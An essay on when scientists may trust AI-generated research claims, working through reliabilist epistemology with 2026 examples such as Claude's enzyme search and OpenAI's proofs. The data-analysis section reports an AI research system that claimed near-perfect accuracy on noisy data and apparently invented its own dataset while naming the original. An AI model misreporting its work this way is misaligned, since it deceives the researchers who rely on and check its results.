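# How to establish the reliability of AI-generated scientific claims in a new domain

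## What it means to call an AI research system reliable

AI research systems are programs, most of them built on large language models, that search literature and data, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and write up results. By the end of 2026 they were producing mathematical proofs, data analyses, predictions about molecules and whole papers, often in fields where hardly anyone had checked their earlier claims. May a scientist believe such a claim without being able to follow how the system reached it? This is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, and also a practical question about testing.

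AI executives expect language models to change biology as they have already changed programming and mathematics, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. A case from September 2026 involves Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude. It had formed a biology research group that spring and presented the group's early results in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks on their own, spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases. They looked through more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. The company estimates that this would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted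 by Claude model*.

One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists tested the find in the lab and saw that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, replied that the results do not demonstrate gene editing. The model has a long record in code but almost none in molecular biology, which raises the question of how far to believe its claim.

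### Goldman's proposal

Process reliabilism is the theory of justification that fits this situation most naturally, because it does not require a believer to understand how a process works. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) begins with ways of forming beliefs that nearly everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. These often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Goldman concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Justification therefore comes in degrees. A hiker who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is there than one who glimpses it far off, because hasty looks at distant things are more likely to produce false beliefs.

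The theory requires a high share of true beliefs but not certainty, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman wanted to explain the standards people ordinarily apply, and people ordinarily count beliefs from eyesight or memory as justified, even though both sometimes fail. Requiring certainty would disqualify nearly everything anyone believes, including most of science. Goldman didn't specify how high the share must be, because he thought the everyday concept was too vague to yield a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) places the threshold below 1.0 and well above 0.5.

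Reasoning needs a weaker standard, since flawless inference from false premises can still produce a falsehood. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true *when its inputs are true*, and he counts the resulting belief as justified only if the input beliefs were justified too. An AI system that analyses a dataset is at best conditionally reliable, because a corrupt dataset will corrupt its conclusion. Goldman also concedes in a note that a series of processes, each reliable but imperfect, may be extremely unreliable taken together. If ten independent steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). This is a concern for agents that work unattended for 21 hours, unless something catches the errors along the way.

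Even a belief produced by a reliable process is unjustified if proper use of the believer's other evidence would lead them to give it up. Goldman imagines a man, Jones, whose trustworthy parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and later developed pseudo-memories of that period. Jones's memories are genuine and come from a reliable process, but after hearing his parents' story he is no longer justified in trusting them. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. News that an AI system had invented data on a similar task would be a defeater for belief in its next analysis, even if that analysis happened to be sound.

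Goldman confined belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. To apply his theory to AI, we have to extend the process to include a computer and perhaps a laboratory, ending with a scientist who accepts the result. In this wider sense, a process is reliable if it produces a high share of true beliefs in the circumstances where people use it.

### Being reliable and being known to be reliable

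To know something, a person must believe it, be justified in believing it, and be right. Since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, philosophers have generally agreed that these three conditions are not enough. Suppose an AI system with an excellent record predicts a molecule's shape correctly, but only because two mistakes cancelled out. A chemist who accepts the prediction has a justified true belief, but most people would hesitate to say that she *knew* the shape, because she was right by luck. Justification is a more useful notion than knowledge for someone who has to decide today whether to accept a claim, because knowledge depends partly on whether the claim is true, and that has not yet been established.

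The word "tendency" in Goldman's definition can mean either a frequency, the share of truths that a process actually produces over the long run, or a propensity, which also takes in the results it would produce in realistic situations that never occur. Goldman deliberately left the meaning vague because people ordinarily assume that the frequency they have observed will hold both over the long run and in those situations. That assumption is safe for eyesight, but it is the point in dispute for an AI system in a new field. If 18 of a system's 20 checked claims in organic chemistry were true, the observed frequency for those claims is 90 per cent, but this does not establish the system's propensity to be right about viral enzymes.

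Goldman also held that a person can be justified in a belief without knowing that they are. Someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence and has long since forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing the fact, even though they can't show why. The same distinction raises two separate questions about AI in science. The first is whether a system's reliability would justify belief in what it produces. This is a philosophical question, and critics of reliabilism answer no even for an imaginary clairvoyant who is never wrong. The second is how anyone can find out that a system is reliable. Answering that takes evidence, and a biologist who agrees with Goldman completely could still have no idea whether Claude is reliable about the genes of viruses.

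### Generators and workflows

Much confusion about the reliability of "the AI" comes from not specifying whether the phrase means the generator or the workflow. The generator is the AI system that produces a claim, without any later checks. The workflow is the generator plus all the checks and filters that a claim passes before anyone accepts it. The two can differ enormously in reliability.

An AI research system can be reliable even if the model generating its claims is usually wrong, provided that scientists believe only the claims that pass a good test. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, and somewhat more than 20 per cent of the designs did so. If we treat each design as a claim that the protein will bind, most of the claims were wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory test passes 95 per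 cent of the designs that bind and 2 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 designs, 20 of which bind, the test would pass on average 19 that bind and 1.6 that don't, so about 92 per cent of the claims that pass would be true.

The share of accepted claims that are true depends on the base rate, the share of true claims among those the generator proposes. If *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true claims that the check passes and *f* is the share of false claims that it passes, this share is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For example, if a check passes 95% of good designs and 2% of bad ones, and only one design in a hundred is good, it accepts 0.95 good designs for every 1.98 bad ones. About two thirds of the accepted designs are then bad. A check that makes one generator safe to use can therefore be too weak for another, or for the same generator on harder problems.

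Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, defends the use of error-prone generators on similar grounds. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting molecular structures, sometimes invents orderly structure in regions that have none. Its developers penalised physically impossible shapes during training, and the system attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction so that biologists can discount the doubtful parts. Rathkopf attributes the reliability to this whole arrangement. A good record therefore applies only to the workflow that produced it, and not to a version without the laboratory test or the expert who discards the silly suggestions.

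### Domains, records and confidence

A track record consists of a generator or workflow's past claims that someone has independently checked, and the results, including failures. For Anthropic's enzyme search, it would have to cover what happened to all 20 shortlisted candidates, not only the system that made the news.

A track record also has to belong to a domain, meaning a field together with a type of question and a type of claim, across which one expects the record to carry over. In the protein campaign, the overall success rate was above 20 per cent, but the rate on single targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Although designing proteins that bind looks like a single domain, someone with a new target cannot tell from the average which end of that range to expect. Goldman saw the root of this difficulty in his own theory: one can describe a process broadly or narrowly, and its reliability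 varies with the description.

A system's record matters more when the system is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its steps from input to output in terms of the subject matter. Traditional weather forecasting is fairly transparent because its programs solve the equations of fluid motion, and a meteorologist can say what each quantity stands for. GenCast, an AI weather model, has no explicit representation of fluid dynamics, yet Rathkopf reports that it equals or beats the leading European system on several standard measures. Nobody can judge such a model by inspecting its physics, so trust in it has to rest largely on tests and on what is known about how the developers built and trained it.

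Test results may not hold under distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and those it is later used on. A program that reads X-rays may do well on properly exposed images and badly on dark ones, and a test set without dark images would not reveal this weakness. A new scientific field can also differ from the old one in ways that affect a system's performance, but researchers may not know which differences matter.

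Some systems also state how confident they are. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct claims, so that about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives 80 per cent confidence turn out true. GenCast produces many forecasts from different random starting points, and forecasters compare how widely these scatter with how far their average misses the actual weather. Rathkopf reports a ratio of scatter to error close to 1 across a range of forecast periods, which means the scatter is a fair guide to the error. A well-calibrated system can still be unreliable. For example, a generator that gives every claim 50 per cent confidence and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but half of its claims are false. Good calibration still makes it possible for a workflow to keep the confident claims and drop the rest, provided that the system remains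 well calibrated in the new domain.

### Four kinds of claim

The output of AI research systems in late 2026 falls roughly into proofs, data analyses, predictions about the world, and syntheses or interpretations. The division matters because each kind can be checked in a different way.

Mathematical proofs permit the strictest test of reliability. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced several results, including a refutation by its models of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how much computation certain problems require. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, the company said that the proof had since passed verification in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Not all mathematical output comes in a form that a program can check. OpenAI had been criticized for releasing hundreds of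 manuscripts without peer review, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that it asked outside academics to act as "shepherds" for the new results. The physicists among them chose to write their own account of a result in quantum field theory before OpenAI released the AI's material.

The natural way to check a data analysis is to rerun the code on the original data and read the logs. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a test that shows why reading the finished paper is not enough. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2, a now old system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, a dataset with added noise that made a perfect score impossible. The system reported 95 and sometimes 100 per cent accuracy. In some runs it had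 apparently made up its own dataset, while its write-up named the original.

Predictions about the physical world have to be tested against what happens. Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one had AI systems plan 384 chemical reactions, which a robotic laboratory then carried out. Inc. Russia reports that most of them failed at first. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions, and the project eventually made 52 compounds. The failures could be detected because a reaction either gives the product or does not. They also show how much the final success depended on a workflow that included chemists.

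Syntheses and interpretations are the hardest claims to check. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to attribute an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat. Humphries then obtained the man's diary and found an entry describing the making of one of the drawings. Few interpretive claims can be checked against a record like this. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's 83-page proposal about quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, drew praise from OpenAI's chief executive and a charge of a "publicity stunt" from the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, and no quick test will show who is right.

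Many announcements combine several kinds of claim, as Anthropic's does. The claim that the repeats sit beside the gene is a data analysis, which anyone with the public sequences can redo. The claim that the repeats produce short RNAs is about the world, and it has been tested once in the laboratory. The claim about gene editing is an untested prediction. The claim of novelty is a synthesis of the literature, and it was challenged within days. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research described the same signatures and that he had shared it with Claude through a private account. He said that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work, and thought it more plausible that human knowledge had guided the search more than the company acknowledged. Either possibility would weaken the finding as evidence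 of how Claude performs on its own on a problem nobody has solved before, though neither would affect the claim about where the repeats sit in the viral DNA.

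## Whether a reliable process is enough for knowledge

Suppose a biologist accepts Claude's claim that a row of DNA repeats sits beside a certain viral gene, and the process behind her belief usually leads to truths. Under Goldman's theory, she is justified as long as nothing else she knows counts against the claim. Critics have disputed that verdict for more than forty years. Some doubt that "the process" refers to anything definite. Others think reliability can't justify a belief if the believer is unaware of it, or object that the theory makes it too easy to certify a source using its own outputs. In 2026 Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argued that generative AI can be reliable without giving knowledge to the people who trust it.

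### Which process has to be reliable

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) begins with a woman called Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The chain of events from the light striking her eyes to her belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and Smith's process belongs to countless types. These include forming a belief by sight, judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. People generally do the last of these badly, though here the obstruction was a pane of glass. The types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism cannot be used to assess Smith's belief until someone specifies which type counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

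A claim made by an AI system raises the same problem. Suppose a model runs a search program on DNA sequences and concludes that repeats of a certain length lie beside a certain gene. Suppose also that justification requires a success rate of at least 80 per cent. The figures below are invented.

| Reference class | Checked claims that were true | Success rate | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs of language models | 6,500 of 10,000 | 65% | No |
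| All outputs of this model | 850 of 1,000 | 85% | Yes |
| This model's claims in enzymology | 12 of 30 | 40% | No |
| This model's results from running code on DNA sequences | 48 of 50 | 96% | Yes |

The claim belongs to all four classes, and the verdict changes from each row to the next. Checking more claims wouldn't settle which verdict is right, because the classes' success rates may really differ. Continuing to narrow the class doesn't help either, because the narrowest class contains only this claim. Its success rate is 100 per cent if the claim is true and zero if it is false, so finding the rate requires already knowing whether the claim is true.

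Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and avoid relying on a prior judgement about how good the believer's evidence is. Choosing the class case by case fails the first requirement. They compare it to explaining horse races by the theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding which horses were suitable after the race. A laboratory could do the same with an AI system by crediting a success to "our model on sequence data" and dismissing a failure as "early experiments in biology".

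They also reject the proposal to describe the process in full causal detail. Their example is a man who recognises elms by counting the notches on a leaf and dividing by six, because he believes nine is the elm's magic number. His reasoning is absurd, but only an elm ever gives him the visual experience that triggers it, so the fully specified process never errs. The problem is worse in mathematics. A process specified so narrowly that it can produce only one proposition, a theorem, is perfectly reliable because a theorem cannot be false. A model that reached a true theorem through a worthless argument would then count as having used a perfectly reliable process.

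The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts by defenders of reliabilism to find a better rule. Jack Lyons specifies a process by the algorithm a mind runs and the value of every variable that affects it in a lawlike way, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. James Beebe takes the broadest class that is statistically uniform, meaning that dividing it further would not change the success rate. Beebe's rule suits AI fairly well, since engineers can run a model on thousands of cases and see where its success rate changes. In the table, it would exclude the class of all the model's outputs, because the rate falls from 85 to 40 per cent in enzymology. But Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or divides classes so finely that "reliable" just means "true".

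Other philosophers appeal to common sense. When Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, the viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had reached them, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements about justification. Goldman himself came to doubt that anyone needs to name the one correct type of process. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots and rightly concludes that she has *some* reliable technique, although he couldn't describe it.

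Another reply is that everyone has this problem. In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (2010), Michael Bishop argues that it arises whenever someone defends a belief by reasoning that it came from a reliable method. Conee disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013), and Matheson, in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015), maintains that evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the believer's evidence, has no similar problem. Bishop seems to be right about opaque AI systems, because their users have to rely largely on track records, and an evidentialist must also decide which track record is evidence for the particular claim.

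Choosing a reference class is harder in a new domain, because all of these replies draw on experience that a new domain lacks. Decades of research on vision have shown that lighting matters, but nobody has a comparable list of the conditions that matter for a language model working on viral enzymes. Beebe's rule needs enough checked cases to show where the success rate changes, and the classes that seem most relevant may contain no checked cases. Henry can trust Geraldine's technique because he has watched her take the same kind of shot. If she moved to a windy outdoor court, he would need to know which parts of her technique the wind affects. Reliability also changes over time, as weather forecasting has shown, and an AI company may replace a model before anyone has checked much of its work. Researchers can at least name the reference class before they see the results, and split it wherever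 the success rates differ. They can then treat how much a record from a neighbouring field should count as a statistical question.

### Clairvoyants and Mr Truetemp

Even if everyone agreed on the process, a believer might have no idea that it was reliable. Laurence BonJour thought this refuted reliabilism. *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out the imaginary clairvoyants he used to argue the point. Each correctly believes, through a reliable power, that the President is in New York. Samantha keeps the belief despite evidence that he is elsewhere. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud ignores massive evidence from her friends that no such power exists. A reliabilist can agree that these three are unjustified, because they all disregard evidence they have. Norman's case is harder for a reliabilist to answer, because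 the belief simply comes to him one day and he has no evidence about the President or for or against his power.

BonJour holds that Norman is irresponsible to hold his belief, since from his own point of view he has no reason to think it true. Suppose Norman also believes, from ordinary sources, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on one of the two beliefs. According to BonJour, the rational bet is on the belief about the Attorney General, even though Norman's clairvoyance is completely reliable.

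In Keith Lehrer's version, which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes at length, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is only slightly puzzled by these thoughts and never looks at a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Truetemp surely doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

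A chemist who copies a melting point from a model without knowing how often the model is right is in much the same position as Norman. Her position changes if she has seen the model's record. BonJour accepts that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. BonJour's objection therefore allows scientists to rely on opaque AI systems, but only if they have evidence that the systems work.

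These cases are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people who had first read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature than people who read his story first. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer leaves out so much about how the implant would have to work that readers fill the gaps with false assumptions. Norman's belief also has an ordinary counterpart that nobody calls irresponsible. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, points out that people can tell the position of their legs without looking, through a sense that most of them have never heard of.

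Goldman, a reliabilist, later proposed that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on what they have observed, and judge a new case by its resemblance to the ways on those lists. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy, which is on the bad list, so people reject Norman's belief even after hearing that his power never fails. This explains their reaction, but it is little help to a biologist who has language models on her good list for code and on her bad list for citations.

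Lyons instead requires beliefs that aren't based on inference to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did and Norman's power presumably did not. A scientist who reads an AI system's report and thinks about whether to accept it infers the claim from the premise that the system is usually right about such things, so this requirement doesn't apply to her belief. Goldman's own rule for inferred beliefs does apply, and it requires her to have good grounds for that premise.

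### A user who knows the system is untested

Few scientists know as little about an AI system as Norman knows about his clairvoyance. What they know about the system can be a defeater for its claims, just as the false story of amnesia was a defeater for Jones's genuine memories. Goldman's test for a defeater is whether the believer had another reliable process available that, if used, would have led them to give up the belief.

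A user may know that nobody has tested a system in her field. That fact alone is probably not a defeater, because a missing record is not evidence of error. Children know things by sight without any record of how well their eyes work. But such a user usually knows more, perhaps how widely success varied between targets in Anthropic's protein campaign, or that The AI Scientist-v2 apparently made up a dataset. Reasoning carefully from such facts is a reliable process available to her, and it would lead her to suspend judgement. So on Goldman's own theory, her belief in the system's claim is unjustified, even if the system happens to be excellent in her field.

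A colleague who has never heard of these failures has no such defeater, so simple reliabilism may, awkwardly, count him as justified and her as unjustified. Some reliabilists avoid this by also requiring evidence. In a version Goldman suggested in 2011, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process *and* the believer's total evidence supports it. The uninformed colleague is then unjustified too, unless he has some reason to think the system reliable, because its bare statement otherwise gives him little support. That seems the better standard for science, where researchers have to defend their claims to other people and can't be excused for not knowing about a tool's failures.

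BonJour found a further flaw in Goldman's test. He imagines a historian, Cecil, who answers a question by sound archival methods but also owns a crystal ball. The crystal ball generally answers such questions correctly, but would get this one wrong. Because this reliable process was available to Cecil and would have led him to abandon his belief, Goldman's test counts the belief as unjustified, even though it seems perfectly justified. The case becomes realistic if we replace the crystal ball with a chatbot. A historian shouldn't lose her justification just because a usually accurate model *would* give a different answer if she asked it. Once she has read its answer, though, she needs to weigh it as evidence.

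New evidence can also remove a defeater. If Jones found medical records showing that he never had amnesia, he could trust his memories again. A user who learns that a system did well on a fair test in her own field similarly recovers her justification. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* adds that Truetemp lacks the skill an archer gets from practice and instruction, and the curiosity to check his thoughts against a thermometer. The case remains a counterexample to process reliabilism under this argument, but a careful user of AI has what Truetemp lacks, because she has compared the system's answers with something else often enough to learn where they go wrong.

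### Certifying a source by its own outputs

Having an AI system assess its own reliability is faster and less expensive than comparing its answers with something else, but it risks what philosophers call bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with the story of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, although she has no prior reason to think it reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable. When she sees that it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and from these two beliefs she deduces that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable. Perception, deduction and induction are all respectable processes, so every step seems acceptable under reliabilism, yet Roxanne has never checked the tank.

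Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem of such "easy knowledge" affects not only reliabilism but every theory that allows a source to justify beliefs before the believer has grounds for thinking the source reliable. Theories that forbid this have a different problem. They require people to establish that their eyes are reliable before believing anything they see, and it is unclear how anyone could begin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

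Explaining what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure is easier than solving the general problem. One diagnosis is that she conducts a no-lose investigation, which could never in principle count against the gauge. If the gauge were stuck on "full", she would still record an unbroken run of successes. Jonathan Weisberg attributes the fault to epistemic feedback. Roxanne starts from premises about what the gauge reads, infers intermediate conclusions about the fuel level, and uses those to support a final conclusion about the gauge. Feedback occurs when the final conclusion is more probable given the intermediate conclusions than given her original premises. Her beliefs about the tank then add support for the gauge that its readings alone did not provide.

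Unlike Roxanne's gauge, a model that grades its own answers sometimes rejects them, but its grades can still be nearly useless. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, half of them true, and then passes 95 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. Anyone who treated the pass rate as the model's accuracy would report 92.5 per cent, but only 475 of the 925 claims that passed, about 51 per cent, are true. A grader that passed the same share of true claims but only 5 per cent of the false ones would pass 500 claims, and 95 per cent of those would be true. How strongly a pass supports a claim depends on how much more often the grader passes true claims than false ones, and nobody can learn that from the grades alone.

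Asking a model the same question ten times can expose random errors if its answers vary, but a mistaken assumption that the model makes every time will produce ten matching wrong answers.

Using a sibling, another model with similar training, helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each of two graders lets through 10 per cent of false claims and their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of false claims get past both. If they fail on exactly the same claims, 10 per cent still get through, and the second grader increases confidence without catching any more false claims. Hiding the generator's reasoning from the sibling may stop it from copying an error, but won't remove errors that both models learned in training.

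A check is independent for this purpose if it catches the generator's mistakes about as well as it catches mistakes in general. A test with planted errors can mislead, because people may plant errors that neither the generator nor the grader would make. A better test is to collect false claims that the generator made and someone exposed by other means, and count how many the grader catches. Even a copy of the generator may earn some trust as a grader this way, but that trust depends on whatever exposed the errors.

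A model can also help with a check that doesn't depend on its judgments. If it writes a program that recomputes a result from the original data, the computation can contradict the claim, provided the program is correct and really uses those data. Anthropic's laboratory test of the viral repeats was independent in the same way, because the repeats could have failed to produce short RNAs regardless of what Claude had predicted.

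### Pritchard's argument that reliable AI is untrustworthy

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that generative AI is highly likely to give accurate answers but denies that this makes it trustworthy. He first distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects. He argues that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what they tell others, and that generative AI doesn't understand its outputs well enough to believe them. This part of the argument matters little to science, because scientists already rely on instruments, such as spectrometers, that have no beliefs. Pritchard himself discusses a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it, and says that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them.

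Pritchard's case against AI as an instrument depends on safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it *nearly* fail on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but no sensible person would trust it. He argues that knowledge requires safety too. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

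Pritchard compares generative AI to the faulty parachute. It sometimes invents facts and references, and it may describe an image completely wrongly after changes that no human eye can detect. He attributes such failures to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". Training has made accurate answers the default, but the system has no concern for truth to keep it from easily producing falsehoods. Pritchard leaves open whether later kinds of AI could do better, though he doubts that agents will, since developers usually build them on generative models.

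A reliabilist can reply that the parachute is not really reliable. If it nearly fails on every jump, a damp cord or an awkward fall would often make it fail, and Goldman's "tendency" can cover such realistic variations as well as the actual jumps. Orestis Palermos has argued that reliability, suitably understood, implies safety. Pritchard is sceptical, but he sets that view aside and argues only about reliability in the purely statistical sense. His argument therefore doesn't refute a reliabilist who also counts how a process would perform in realistic situations that never came up.

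The lottery is a harder case, because a ticket holder's belief that their ticket lost is very probably true under all realistic conditions and still doesn't seem to be knowledge. But a scientist probably doesn't need what that belief lacks. Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning numbers once in 100,000 draws and a ticket wins once in ten million. A reader's belief about the winning numbers is then a hundred times more likely to be false than the ticket holder's belief. If only the reader has knowledge, knowledge isn't always the better guide to what to rely on. A reliabilist about justification can concede to Pritchard that the ticket holder lacks knowledge and still hold that a scientist may accept a claim that is very probably true.

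The generality problem also arises here, because whether a belief could easily have been false depends on how one describes its basis. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source and gives no error rates for any model or field. A reference that a model recalls from training could easily be wrong, but the same may not be true of a count it obtained by running a tested program. Even running code doesn't guarantee safety if the system may substitute another dataset without reporting it, so safety has to be established separately for each use of AI.

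Pritchard's account also explains how an unsafe generator can be part of a safe workflow. He notes that parachutes have a reserve so that one failure doesn't kill the jumper. If each chute fails once in a hundred jumps and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 jumps, but if one careless person packed both, the reserve may add much less protection. He accepts that people can gain knowledge using generative AI if they combine it with independent support, and denies only that they can gain it by simply trusting the AI. By that standard, a biologist who looks up the viral sequence and finds the repeats beside the gene can know that they are there, even though Claude pointed them out. If the biologist's only reason for believing that the biological system edits genes is that an AI suggested it, the biologist doesn't know this, even if it turns out to be true.

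## How a user can be justified in believing that an opaque system is reliable

A biologist who wants to rely on Claude's claims about viral genes needs evidence that such claims are usually right, and she can't get it by inspecting the model's inner workings. Scientists had a similar problem with computer simulations long before they had language models. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how anyone can be justified in believing the results of a simulation whose steps are too many and too fast for a person to check. Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's process reliabilism to computers.

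### Computational reliabilism

Someone who knows how a processor works could justify every step of a program that prints a two-word greeting, but nobody could do that for a large simulation. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher is still justified in believing a large simulation's results if the simulation is reliable.

So far this is Goldman's view applied to one kind of process. But Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for considering a test of the simulation reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require this, so they think it can't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing. The requirement creates a chain of tests. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random distribution of residents, so its results depend on the program that generates the random numbers, and that program needs testing too. Durán and Formanek admit they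 can't say where the chain ends. In practice, researchers usually stop at a method that nobody involved has reason to doubt.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and rank verification and validation highest. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves its equations, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the world. Verification doesn't require a track record, but it mostly doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody wrote down equations of viral genetics for the model to solve. It does apply to code that the model writes. For example, a biologist could run Claude's search program on an artificial DNA sequence with repeats in known places and see whether the program finds them. Validation requires measurements from the domain, so in a new domain somebody has to make them. Even then, researchers have to judge whether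 the system will be as accurate in the conditions where they plan to use it as it was in the tested ones.

Robustness analysis tests whether models built in different ways give the same result. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people mixed evenly within each area. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak agreed closely, but the second model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher. The researchers traced this difference to the assumption of even mixing.

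Agreement between two models is evidence that doesn't require a track record, because people can check it without knowing the right answer. But the models have to differ in structure and not just in their settings, so asking the same language model a reworded question wouldn't qualify. Ajelli's simulations also shared their initial conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both.

The third source is a history of successful and failed implementations. A system in a new domain has no such history, but its parts may have one. If a research agent uses a sequence-alignment program that biologists have relied on for decades, that program's record still counts as evidence. But Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.

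The remaining source of justification is expert knowledge, which experts use to choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they note that climate scientists depend on it more than on validation because data are scarce. Data are scarce in any new domain, so users there have to rely heavily on the weakest source. Expert knowledge is also badly suited to judging surprising discoveries, because unexpected truths and errors both fall outside the range that experts expect.

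### Reliability indicators for machine learning

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It defines a reliability indicator as anything that counts in favour of an algorithm's reliability, other than insight into its inner workings, and sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny.

Technical performance includes accuracy, data handling and the ability to cope with a change of domain. Users can also learn from past failures. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly or built in a backup to stop a fault. An engineer who finds the same omissions in a new system has reason to distrust it before it has made any mistakes. Nobody has an accuracy figure for a new domain yet, but users can ask how the developers collected their data and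 how far accuracy fell when they moved the system to other unfamiliar fields.

High accuracy can also mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate convicted or wanted people from everyone else. It scored 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, though Durán misreads it as meaning that about 95 per cent of the faces were classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that the network still gave no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because its categories had no connection with anything known about crime. Who counts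 as a criminal depends partly on laws and social conditions, which photographs of faces do not record.

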